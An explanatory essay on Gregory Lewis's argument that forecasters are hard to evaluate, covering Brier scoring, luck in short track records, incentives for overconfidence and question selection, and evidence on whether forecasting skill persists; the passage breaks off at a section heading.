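# Gregory Lewis on the difficulty of judging forecasters

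## Why Lewis wanted to compare forecasters, and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting numerical probabilities on future events, say a 70% chance that a ceasefire holds until June, and later checking them against what happened. Its modern form owes much to a series of tournaments that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Its most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 1–2% according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, became the first "superforecasters". A successor company, Good Judgment, now runs Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can make forecasts. The site has more than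 100,000 users, according to the company's *Who are the Superforecasters?* Metaculus is another large public platform. Both platforms publish scores and leaderboards, and people might naturally hope to use these to tell whose judgement to trust.

Gregory Lewis, in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, argues that judging forecasters is much harder than it sounds, even with a long record. He first posted the piece on 8 September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and published a revised version on his own site on 17 November 2023. He had trained in medicine and public health and worked as a junior doctor. By the spring of 2020 he was acting head of biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global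 catastrophic biological risks*. He became a superforecaster in 2021, after writing the first version, according to *Team achievements*, the membership page of Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belongs to. The page gives his score on Good Judgment Open, as of May 2023, as 0.226 against a median of 0.313. Lower scores are better, so Lewis does well on the kind of measure he questions.

### The Brier score

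Both of those numbers are Brier scores. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried, much as Lewis did, that forecasters who knew how their superiors would mark them could spend more effort on the marking scheme than on the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that temptation. Each forecast is scored by squaring the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), then adding up the squares. The Brier score is the average of these totals over all the forecasts.

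Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no". If the answer is yes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it is no, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5 either way. Many writers square only the gap for "yes", which halves every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which always saying 50% scores 0.25. A "Brier score of 0.2" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is stated. Good Judgment Open and Lewis use the scale from 0 to 2.

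The important property of the score is that honesty minimises it on average. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster believes and *q* the probability the forecaster reports. The expected score is

2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]
= 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on the report at all; it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. For someone who believes 70%, the choices look like this:

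| Reported chance of "yes" | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

Forecasting 100% gives the best score seven times in ten but a worse score on average. Statisticians call such a rule *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the forecast she believes. The rule is *strictly* proper if no other forecast does as well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

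Plausible rules can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a simple rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. For the chance of rolling a six on a fair die, a forecaster who honestly says about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This rule is also proper, but its scores are not comparable with Brier scores.

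A recent proposal shows how easily a score can stop being strictly proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, object that nobody can picture a squared unit of probability. They propose a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the 0-to-1 Brier score, expressed as a percentage. They call it strictly proper because it ranks everyone in the same order as the original. A reader doubted this, and for a single question the reader is right. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect an index of 58% if they report 70%, and an index of 70% if they report 100%. Over many questions the incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes, because one answer barely changes the average Brier score under the root, and the index is a reasonable way to read a long record.

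Brier's guarantee is also limited to the expected score on one forecast. It does not cover a prize for finishing first, or an average over questions that each forecaster picks. Lewis accepts that the score is a fairly pure measure of performance, but most of the problems he raises come from using it to compare forecasters.

### Four reasons to forecast

Lewis lists four benefits of forecasting, and two of them don't require comparing forecasters. The first is training, since predicting the future is useful to anyone who hopes to change it, and people seem to improve with practice. The second is the accuracy of the community. Unpractised forecasters usually beat chance but tend to be inaccurate and overconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their evidence supports. An aggregate of many such forecasts does better than its members would alone, so everyone who takes part contributes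 to a common good. Lewis thinks this is especially valuable on topics that few people outside effective altruism bother to forecast.

The third benefit is self-knowledge, which Lewis also calls "calibration". That word usually means the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, which forecasters can check without comparing themselves to others. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters had said 80% or more, it rained about half the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily a good one. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts got a better score, 0.19, because they partly separated the wet occasions from the dry ones.

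Lewis wants forecasters to know how they compare with others so that their opinions can be given the right weight. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people were asking him for forecasts, often framed as advice, and he thought he should give them his record along with his answer. In his example, Alice forecasts worse than the average person. If she doesn't tell people this, listeners who would otherwise discount her view will give it the same weight as everyone else's and reach worse conclusions.

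The fourth purpose is to evaluate other people. Lewis has long argued for epistemic modesty, the position that one should give heavy weight to what others believe and not privilege one's own view of the arguments. On that position, asking which camp has better judgement is often a better way to settle a public dispute than asking which argument seems stronger. But the usual evidence about judgement is poor. People remember and report their successes more readily than their failures, and occasional bets leave too coarse a record to show much. Lewis considers expertise, status and an impressive prose style inaccurate substitutes. He expects a public forecasting record to be better evidence than any of these, and he wrote the piece as an enthusiast for keeping such records.

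### What ranking costs

Lewis then imagines that every effective altruist forecasts on Metaculus, that a credible ranking of them exists, and that people start using it to judge one another. He expects this to do three kinds of damage, even if the ranking is accurate.

People who fear for their rank may learn more slowly, though Lewis says only that fear of failure has a mixed reputation as an aid to learning. People near the bottom may also leave, and Lewis concedes that he might not have written the piece had his own scores been far below par. Those who leave lose a chance to improve, which matters even to someone who will never be good, and the crowd loses forecasts that can improve its average. Suppose the evidence supports 50%, two strong forecasters have read the same misleading article and say 60%, and a weak one who has not read it says 30%. The average of all three is 50%, but without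 the weak forecaster it is 60%.

A third drawback of ranking forecasters is that it encourages secrecy. One forecaster can rise only if another falls, so a forecaster who finds good evidence does better to keep it private. Sharing a useful source doesn't hurt a forecaster's plain Brier score, but it does hurt a comparative score. On Metaculus, the Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's score and everyone else's on the same question, and Metaculus points out that these scores always sum to zero. A forecaster who posts a helpful link without changing their own forecast will see their Peer score drop as the others improve.

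There is some evidence that this happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments, and suggest that forecasters may be withholding information because they have an incentive to. Blank comments are weak evidence, since writing out one's reasoning also takes work, and Sempere and Lawsen note that people who explain their forecasts benefit from having their mistakes corrected. They also describe a cruder tactic, in which a forecaster makes bad predictions from several fake accounts so that the real account looks better compared with the crowd. They did not think deliberate misinformation was an urgent problem on forecasting sites in 2021, but they cite fake polls circulated on the betting market PredictIt. After one of these appeared to show the musician Kid Rock leading a sitting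 senator in Michigan, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The motive is uncertain, and one political scientist who looked into the poll thought its makers mainly wanted to make fools of the press.

### Mixing accuracy with activity

Lewis says platforms know about these problems, so they do not reward relative accuracy alone. They give badges for explanations, let users upvote comments, or build rankings that combine accuracy with activity. He suspects Good Judgment has similar reasons for not publishing exactly how it picks new superforecasters from its public site. The company mentions only accuracy, quality and "other factors".

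Lewis thinks composite scores are often the better kind, and he argues for them with two invented forecasters. Alice starts out poor, practises diligently, and becomes a good but not great forecaster who contributes regularly. Bob is naturally brilliant but stays only long enough to build a record he can boast about. Alice's contribution is typically more valuable and more praiseworthy, and a site that wants good crowd forecasts should encourage people like her. But someone who faces a hard decision and can consult only one of them should ask Bob. A score that ranks Alice above Bob would mislead that person.

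The Metaculus points system, which was the site's main score until late 2023, shows how far the two aims can differ. In general, users lost points only when they were both confident and wrong, so they could expect to gain by answering every question. Sempere and Lawsen reported that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median on every question. They also found that at least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. This did not greatly worry them, because pure copying is dull and people who copy with small adjustments may still improve the community forecast. But a high place on the leaderboard could be of very little use in choosing an adviser.

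Metaculus has since separated the parts of its composite score. Its *Medals FAQ* lists separate leaderboards for comments, question writing and two kinds of accuracy. Baseline Accuracy keeps a property of the old score that Metaculus found appealing, that more good predictions mean a higher score. Peer Accuracy is for people who, according to Metaculus, prefer to concentrate on fewer questions. Having separate leaderboards addresses part of Lewis's objection to composites, which is that nobody can recover the individual parts from the total. It does nothing about secrecy, because Peer scores sum to zero.

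### Goodhart's law and a reply

Lewis traces the whole difficulty to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People forecast for a mix of reasons that varies from person to person. Even a score that closely fits one of those reasons won't match it exactly, and people who chase the score will widen the gap. The score will fit the other reasons less well. For example, rewarding accuracy can drive people away, while rewarding participation can produce a lot of activity that adds little. Lewis had hoped to end with a solution but admits that finding one "is beyond me". He advises treating scores as useful indicators without fixating on any of them.

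A commenter on the Forum post, also an active forecaster, thought that effective altruists risked being too clever about Goodhart's law. Reducing a complicated reality to a few numbers always loses information, but imperfect numbers are often good enough. Machine learning researchers competed for years on image and speech benchmarks with obvious flaws, and their systems still became very good at recognising images and speech. Managers set crude targets that their staff game to some degree, and many of the firms still make a profit.

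The commenter described the exchange with Lewis as violent agreement and shared his view that people should be wary of taking scores too seriously. In 2020 the commenter even preferred an informal test, asking which forecasters other forecasters respect, to any score then available. The commenter listed weaknesses of this test, including that fluent talkers probably win more respect than their accuracy deserves. Lewis and the commenter differ mostly on where to put the effort. Lewis advises balance in using existing scores, while the commenter wanted people to try hard to build better ones and thought five to fifteen years might be enough.

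The analogies only partly support the commenter. A firm that sets a bad target can find out from its accounts, and the buyer of a speech recogniser soon notices whether it works. Someone who uses a leaderboard to choose an adviser usually has no such second check, and so depends more on the score being right. Still, the examples count against the most pessimistic reading of Lewis, that a score people can game is worthless. How far people can rely on a score depends on the size of its distortions, and Lewis's own results on Good Judgment Open give some idea of how large these can be.

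## Why short track records reward luck and overconfidence

The shortest possible track record is a single question. Good Judgment Open shows who did best on each one, and Lewis says these people are typically overconfident forecasters who bet 0% or 100% on the day the question opened and got lucky. In 2020, Lewis had called them "invariably" overconfident. Such bets score worse on average than honest forecasts, but they usually do better on a single question. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, someone who says 0% from the first day gets a perfect score four times in five, and nobody can beat that score.

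### Lewis's best and worst results

The site also groups questions into "challenges", each with its own leaderboard. Lewis thinks these are somewhat better evidence, since good forecasters often finish near the top. But his own results have ranged from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile, which is below average.

Lewis's best result came on a set of a dozen questions. On many of them he was at about 20% while the crowd was at about 40%, and none of the events happened. Lewis says he was lucky even if he did know better than the crowd. If he had given 20% to all twelve events, 20% was correct, and the events were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was 0.8¹², or about 7%.

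The result would also make Lewis look three times as far ahead of the crowd as he was. Each time an event fails to happen, a forecast of 20% beats one of 40% by 0.24. The expected advantage is only 0.08, because one time in five the event happens and the crowd scores better. In 21% of such sets, four or more events would happen and the crowd would beat him, even though he had every probability right.

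A clean sweep is still evidence in his favour. If the crowd's 40% had been correct, it would have happened only 0.2% of the time, about thirty times less often. But it favours someone who said 0% to everything even more, although that person was wrong about every probability. Real questions in a set are also often related. If the events tend to happen or fail together, a clean sweep is more likely than 7% and is weaker evidence.

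Lewis's worst result came on a set of questions where he beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events but did badly on one question with a middling probability. A modest mistake can be enough to cause this. In the invented example below, the forecaster beats the crowd on eleven of twelve questions but still scores worse overall.

| | Forecaster says | Crowd says | Forecaster's score | Crowd's score |
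|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eleven events that don't happen | 5% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| One event that happens | 40% | 50% | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| Average over twelve questions | | | 0.065 | 0.060 |

The eleven successes gain 0.165 in total and the one failure loses 0.22. Because the Brier score squares the error, a ten-point difference changes the score a lot when the errors are large and hardly at all when they are small. Lewis considered rescaling the scores within each question, or using a rule that is more sensitive to unlikely events. He thought forecasters could easily exploit either change by confidently predicting that unlikely things won't happen. On a small set of questions, this would usually earn a lot of points but occasionally lead to a disastrous score.

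He also points out that rightly cautious forecasters can score worse through bad luck. Suppose the crowd gives 5% to each of six independent events and the correct figure is 10%. There is a 53% chance that none of them happens, in which case the crowd scores better than a forecaster who said 10%.

### Ten events at 90%

Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022), gives a neat example of how overconfidence can pass for skill. Ten events each have a 90% chance of happening, and the crowd correctly says 90%. An overconfident forecaster says 99% to all of them. Nine happen and one doesn't, as one would expect. The forecaster was closer to the truth than the crowd on nine questions out of ten, but has the worse score:

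Crowd: (9 × 0.02 + 1.62) / 10 = 0.180
Overconfident forecaster: (9 × 0.0002 + 1.9602) / 10 = 0.196

Each success gains the overconfident forecaster about 0.02 on the crowd, and each failure costs 0.34. To stay ahead, this person needs more than 17 successes for every failure, and the true odds supply only nine. In the long run the crowd is bound to win. In the short run, if the events are independent, the overconfident forecaster has a good chance of looking better:

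| Questions | Chance that the 99% forecaster has the better score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 39% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 6% |

The overconfident forecaster's chance of coming out ahead is higher with 20 questions than with 10 because of the 17-to-1 requirement. A single failure puts them behind on a record of up to 18 questions, but from 19 questions onwards they have enough successes to make up for one failure. Even a record of 50 questions would mislead us about one time in nine.

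### How many questions it takes

We can estimate how long a record has to be. Suppose each event has true probability *p*, and one forecaster says *p* while another is off by *d*. Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, notes that the uncertainty of the events adds the same amount to both expected scores. The first forecaster therefore has an expected lead of 2*d*² per question.

Luck makes the actual lead vary. The lead on a question differs by 4*d* depending on whether the event happens, so its standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from their average) is 4*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). For the average over *N* independent questions, this is divided by √*N*. If we want the expected lead to be two standard deviations, so that luck reverses the order only about 2% of the time, then

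2*d*² = 2 × 4*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √*N*,

which gives

*N* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

If the true probability is 20%, as Lewis forecast, and the crowd says 40%, *N* is 64 questions, about five times as many as he had. Telling the 90% forecaster from the 99% one takes about 178. If each event has a 50% chance and one forecaster is off by ten points, it takes 400. Halving the error quadruples the number. The questions must also be separate and unrelated, so a forecast that stands for a hundred days counts as only one question.

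In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an upper limit on the effect of luck that we can calculate without them. Let *δ* be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two people's forecasts. The standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is less than *δ*/√*N* on MacKay's 0-to-1 scale, and less than twice that on Lewis's scale. So if two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the limit after 100 questions is 0.01, and their scores should differ by more than twice the limit (0.02, or 0.04 on Lewis's scale) before we conclude that one is better.

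MacKay tried this on football tournaments that his mathematics department at York ran for its members. He won the first, on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, by 0.002. His rule of thumb called for a margin of about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. In both tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third. He thought the scores could rank the top 15 or 20 players only to within three to five places either way.

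Simulations at Metaculus gave a similar impression. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a staff member compared a forecaster who knew every true probability with others whose forecasts contained random errors. In one case, even 100 questions produced a statistically significant difference less than half the time. One reader concluded instead that the simulated forecasters must have been too similar, because scores among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about as much as the largest errors in the simulation would produce. The objection is fair, but the gaps on a real leaderboard are also partly luck, as Lewis's dozen questions show, so they overstate the differences in skill.

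### Prizes for the top places

Lewis warns against judging people by their best rankings or their number of top finishes, because overconfidence "amplifies good fortune". In sets like his, with a dozen independent events at 20% each, a forecaster who says 0% on every question has a 7% chance of a perfect score. After twenty sets, this forecaster has a 76% chance of at least one perfect score, but an expected average score of 0.40, worse than the 0.32 of someone who says 20%.

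This gives people who want to win a reason to misreport what they believe. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of five questions, each asking for a number, in which players spread their probability over the possible answers. One player knew the correct distribution for every question, and the 30 others made errors. The player with perfect knowledge finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly, compared with about 10% by pure chance, so perfect knowledge helped very little over five questions. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably a little exaggerated, since Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best, but their direction is unsurprising. The advantage of distorting one question shrank considerably after about ten questions.

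Sempere and Lawsen also ran a version with ten yes/no questions and 35 players, and counted how often each type of player reached the top five. The most successful were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Unskilled forecasters, some of whom were lucky, came second. Skilled forecasters who exaggerated all their probabilities a little came third, and skilled forecasters who gave their best estimates came last.

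Real contestants notice these incentives. MacKay was leading in 2010 with a few matches to go, so he gave more cautious probabilities than he believed to protect his lead. Players just behind the leader have the opposite incentive, to gamble. The department later switched to a logarithmic score, which gives minus infinity to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens. Some players finished with that score because they put 100% on an outcome near the end and were wrong.

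Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing top prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. This removes much of the financial incentive to gamble on risky forecasts. It does less to stop forecasters from gambling for reputation, because they can still choose which results to publicise.

### The crowd moving towards you

Lewis's 2022 post rejects two less formal alternatives to leaderboards. One is to check whether the crowd later moves toward a forecaster's view. If a forecaster says 80% when the crowd says 60%, and the crowd then moves to 80%, the forecaster seems to have been ahead of the others, whatever the outcome.

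This test measures how often the crowd moves towards a forecaster's view, but not how badly the forecaster does when it moves away. In the example of ten events, the crowd starts at 90% and the overconfident forecaster says 99%. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards 100% on the nine events that happen, so the forecaster appears to have anticipated it nine times out of ten. After three questions, there is a 73% chance that the crowd has moved towards the forecaster every time. Lewis imagines such a person asking how often this has to happen before the doubters give in.

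### Forecasts that drift

Another informal test is whether forecasts keep moving in one direction, say from 60% to 63%, 69% and then 72%. On this view, a forecaster who could see the rise coming should have gone straight to 72%. A rational forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn, and should be as likely to rise as to fall.

Lewis replies that rationality requires only that today's forecast equal the average of the forecasts one might hold tomorrow. The possible changes needn't be symmetrical, since a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise.

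Questions with a deadline are the clearest case. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of losing office in any given week, and the question is whether this will happen within ten weeks. The correct forecast today is 40%. After one quiet week it is 37%, and after two it is 34%. A quiet week is 95% likely, so the forecaster can be almost sure that next week's number will be lower. But there is also a 5% chance that the leader falls and the forecast jumps to 100%, and

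0.95 × 37% + 0.05 × 100% = 40%.

A forecaster who tried to get ahead of the drift by saying 0% at the start would simply be overconfident.

Lewis thinks that drift is common even without a deadline. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed would expect the news before polling day to favour Macron more often than not. In Lewis's illustration, good news raises the forecast to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, these average to the original 60%. A forecaster who expected good news should still raise the estimate when it arrives, because it was likely but not certain.

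Lewis overstates this part of the argument. He says that since Macron is 60% likely to win, smaller steps should have a similar bias, but that isn't always true. If a piece of news has only a 55% chance of pointing to the eventual result, a 60% favourite can expect good news just 51% of the time. A rational forecast could even be equally likely to rise or fall by three points. But his main point depends only on the weaker claim that rational forecasts can drift, and the deadline example establishes that.

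Lewis quotes a Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, as an example of the view he rejects. Yudkowsky complained of watching others update slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have jumped to years earlier, and thought that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. A commenter objected that Lewis had misread the post, and that Yudkowsky was specifically criticising Metaculus forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, which had moved a lot in response to progress that forecasters should have expected. Another reader replied that the words were plainly about updating in general. The reference to a random walk supports Lewis's reading, but the objection still matters because a particular group of forecasters can be slow to update, even if drift in their forecasts doesn't prove it by itself.

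A third commenter agreed with Lewis about random walks but thought drift was still some evidence of slow updating. The commenter guessed that the patterns on Metaculus were about twice as likely if its users updated slowly, but admitted making up the number. This view is compatible with Lewis's claim that drift is an unreliable sign. Lewis recommends checking calibration instead, which also requires many questions. If someone's first forecasts on questions are well calibrated but their later ones are increasingly underconfident, they are probably updating too slowly.

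### Evidence that skill lasts

Good forecasters tend to stay good over long records. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between forecasters' performance in one year and the next was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, according to AI Impacts, which takes the figure from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected if success were pure luck.

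Barbara Mellers and colleagues report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions and did not fall back towards the average, as lucky forecasters would be expected to. But some of their continued success probably came from their new teammates. The project put each year's best forecasters into teams together, and teams in the project were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

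A later tournament gives a cleaner test, because it did not move the best performers into elite teams. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a US government competition on geopolitical questions. The first had 326 volunteers and 188 questions, and the second had 547 paid forecasters and 398 questions. They split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half, and correlated people's accuracy on the two using three measures of skill. The correlations were 0.36 to 0.40 in the first season and 0.54 to 0.66 in the second.

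The length of the records may explain much of the difference. The volunteers answered 14 questions each on average, while the paid forecasters answered 55. A standard formula from psychology predicts how much more consistent people's results become on a longer test. With that many more questions, it would raise a correlation of 0.36 to about 0.69. This is only a rough check, since the groups differed and some volunteers answered far more questions than others, but it fits the idea that skill was present in both seasons and luck hid more of it in the first. With a correlation of 0.36, someone who is one standard deviation better than average in the first half should be only about a third of a standard deviation better in the second.

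Himmelstein and colleagues also asked when a record becomes more useful than other information about a person. Tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, taken before the tournament, helped when there was no record, but past performance became the better guide once about 20 questions had closed. This shows only that a short record is better than a weak substitute, not that 20 questions are enough to rank two good forecasters. In the first season, "past performance" also included how active people had been, and until 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts they had made predicted their later accuracy better than their accuracy so far did.

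Himmelstein and colleagues also improved the crowd forecast by giving more weight to people with better records. When they used their most elaborate measure of skill, the crowd's Brier score fell from 0.271 to 0.238 in the first season and from 0.339 to 0.324 in the second. Atanasov (2023) suggests that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts.

How well a record predicts later accuracy may depend on the kind of forecast. Zhu and Ma (2024), who surveyed 1,147 people online, found that past accuracy was less predictive for probability forecasts than for quantile forecasts, in which people give a range of values for an unknown number. It also depends on how accuracy is measured. In the first season, after 80 questions had closed, Himmelstein and colleagues found that a simple measure adjusted for question difficulty explained 34% of the differences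 in forecasters' later accuracy. Also adjusting for when people made their forecasts raised this to 41%, and a model that also gave more weight to the most informative questions raised it to 57%.

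## How the choice of questions and days changes a score

Adjusting for difficulty and timing helped Himmelstein and colleagues because their forecasters had answered different questions on different days. The same is true of nearly everyone on Good Judgment Open. The site shows each forecaster a raw Brier score and a benchmark called the par score, and uses a relative score for its challenge rankings. All three depend on the question set, meaning the questions a person answered and the days on which they had a forecast standing.

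### The raw score

Lewis is glad that the site puts the raw score first, but the score means little by itself. Someone who knows that each event has an 18% chance of happening can expect to score about 0.3, where lower is better. If the chance is 5%, someone who knows it can expect to score about 0.1, and a forecaster would have to say 37% every time to do as badly as 0.3. Lewis thinks we can safely call a forecaster poor for doing worse than a coin flip, but can't conclude much more from the raw score alone.

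A forecaster can also get a Brier score very close to zero by forecasting the obvious, for example by putting 100% on "no" the day before a question closes. Good Judgment Open doesn't score the days before someone's first forecast, so starting late doesn't worsen their raw score.

Sempere and Lawsen prove that forecasters who want a low average score should skip some questions even when they know the true probability. An honest forecast on an event with probability *q* has an expected score of 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at 50%. If a forecaster's average so far is 2*p*(1 − *p*), answering a question with a probability between *p* and 1 − *p* will, on average, make it worse. For Lewis's own average of 0.226, *p* is about 13%, so to protect that score he should skip every question between 13% and 87%. Any forecast from 34% to 66% would worsen his average whatever the outcome, since a 34%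 forecast scores 0.231 even if the event doesn't happen.

Tetlock advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen answer that a platform shouldn't reward people for finding easier questions when it needs answers to the hard ones.

### The par score and the size of the lead

The par score deals with part of this problem. It is the median score of other forecasters on the same questions and days, so a raw score of 0.3 is good if par is 0.4 and bad if par is 0.2. Lewis considers the comparison with par a fairly reliable "single bit of information" about whether someone is better or worse than the typical forecaster, but the size of the gap is much harder to interpret.

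Agreeing with the crowd on some questions shrinks a forecaster's average lead. A forecaster who correctly says 20% when the crowd says 40% can expect to beat the crowd's score by 0.08. If they do this on ten questions and match the crowd on ten others, their average lead falls to 0.04, even with the same judgement. Lewis also gives the example of a crowd at 2% when the right answer is 8%. Someone who says 8% will lose 0.012 to the crowd 92% of the time and gain 0.228 otherwise, for an expected gain of only 0.007. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would lower a good forecaster's average lead.

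The other reason is that some crowds are easier to beat. Lewis finds that political questions on Good Judgment Open attract weaker forecasters, whose comments often amount to faith in a candidate or belief in a conspiracy theory. On technical questions, forecasters may describe a mathematical model and check it against the price of a financial instrument. Suppose Alice answers technical questions and is typically off by 5 percentage points where the crowd is off by 8. Bob answers political questions and is typically off by 10 where the crowd is off by 20. Bob's errors are twice as large as Alice's, but his score is expected to beat the crowd's by 0.06 and hers by only 0.008.

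Lewis concedes that this is partly a good thing, because it sends forecasters to the questions where the crowd most needs correcting. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, made the same point in reply to Sempere and Lawsen. A relative score gives people a reason to answer questions where they think they can improve the crowd forecast, and nobody needs to answer everything, because skipping a question counts as matching the crowd. BenRoesch admitted the incentives were imperfect in some cases but said getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a way to run a platform, but it doesn't help someone choosing between Alice and Bob.

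A platform can remove the reason to skip questions by adding up the leads instead of averaging them, but this rewards people for answering more questions. The score also depends on how the platform defines "the crowd". Copying the crowd forecast gains nothing if the platform compares forecasters with that forecast. But if it compares them with the average of other people's scores, Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast nearly always gains something. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%. A copier who says 40% beats their average score by 0.08 whether or not the event happens, even if the copier knows nothing about the question.

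Researchers have tried other ways to make records comparable. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Good Judgment Project gave anyone who skipped a question or joined it late the average score of the others for the missing days. For their own analysis, the researchers dropped these filled-in scores and measured how many standard deviations each person was from the average on each question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people, which also roughly controls for the date. All these methods correct for hard questions but not for weak opponents.

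### Carrying forecasts forward

Good Judgment Open scores forecasts every day. If someone says 52% on Monday and doesn't update, the site counts them as saying 52% every day until the question closes. Lewis points out that this makes the relative score partly a measure of activity. Suppose two people both beat the crowd by 0.08 on every day they have a forecast standing, but one starts when the question opens and the other when three-quarters of the time has gone. Averaged over the life of the question, the first beats the crowd by 0.08 and the second by 0.02, though they may be equally good judges. The early starter gave the crowd something useful for longer, and *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* includes earliness in its definition of a good forecast, since an accurate sales forecast is worth more a year ahead than five days ahead.

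Carry-forward also rewards people who keep returning to a question, and Lewis's readers disagreed about how much this matters. One thought it made no sense to compare Alice, who updates an election forecast daily as polls come out, with Bob, who updates monthly. This reader suggested scoring them only on days when both had made a forecast, but worried that there might be too few such days.

Another reader argued that how often people update should barely matter if they update at random times. The outcome is the same whichever day the site scores, so an old forecast gets the same score every day it stands. A forecast from a randomly chosen day should therefore score as well, on average, as one updated every day. This argument assumes that each forecast stands for the same length of time on average, which the reader later accepted is not true near the closing date. Flodorner, in *Flodorner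 comments on Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, replied that frequency clearly matters when the answer is almost known before the question closes, or when the right forecast falls steadily as a deadline approaches.

Lewis offered an example of the second kind but said he hadn't checked the arithmetic. A year before the deadline, the true chance of an event is 20%. Alice forecasts 20% and never updates it. Bob forecasts 30% and lowers his forecast in proportion to the time left. The event doesn't happen. On the first day Alice scores better, with 0.08 to Bob's 0.18. Bob's forecast drops below hers after four months, and his average score becomes better than hers just before the end of the ninth. Over the whole year Alice averages 0.08 and Bob 0.06 (0.04 and 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale), so Bob wins, as Lewis said he would.

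The example doesn't show that daily updates are much better than weekly ones. The scores below are for people who all start at 20%, like Alice, but who bring their forecasts down towards zero at different intervals:

| Updates | Average score if the event doesn't happen |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.080 |
| Monthly | 0.030 |
| Weekly | 0.027 |
| Daily | 0.027 |

Most of the benefit comes from returning to the question at all. The reader who doubted that frequency was important was therefore nearly right about weekly and daily forecasters, but wrong about people who forecast once and leave, which Lewis thought most forecasters on the site came close to doing. Checking every day helps more when news arrives suddenly, because the forecaster can react at once. The same reader agreed that active forecasters differ mainly in updating when something has just happened.

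A third commenter thought that staying current was part of being a good forecaster, and that on a random day we should put more trust in the forecast of whichever of Alice and Bob keeps up with events. This commenter had climbed the Metaculus leaderboard in spring 2020 by updating several times a week, then slipped after slowing to once every three to six weeks, and accepted that the later forecasts were worse. The reader who had raised the problem replied that the score was still a poor guide to whom to hire. If Bob updates rarely because nobody pays him to do more, an employer can pay him to update more often.

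### What frequent updating says about skill

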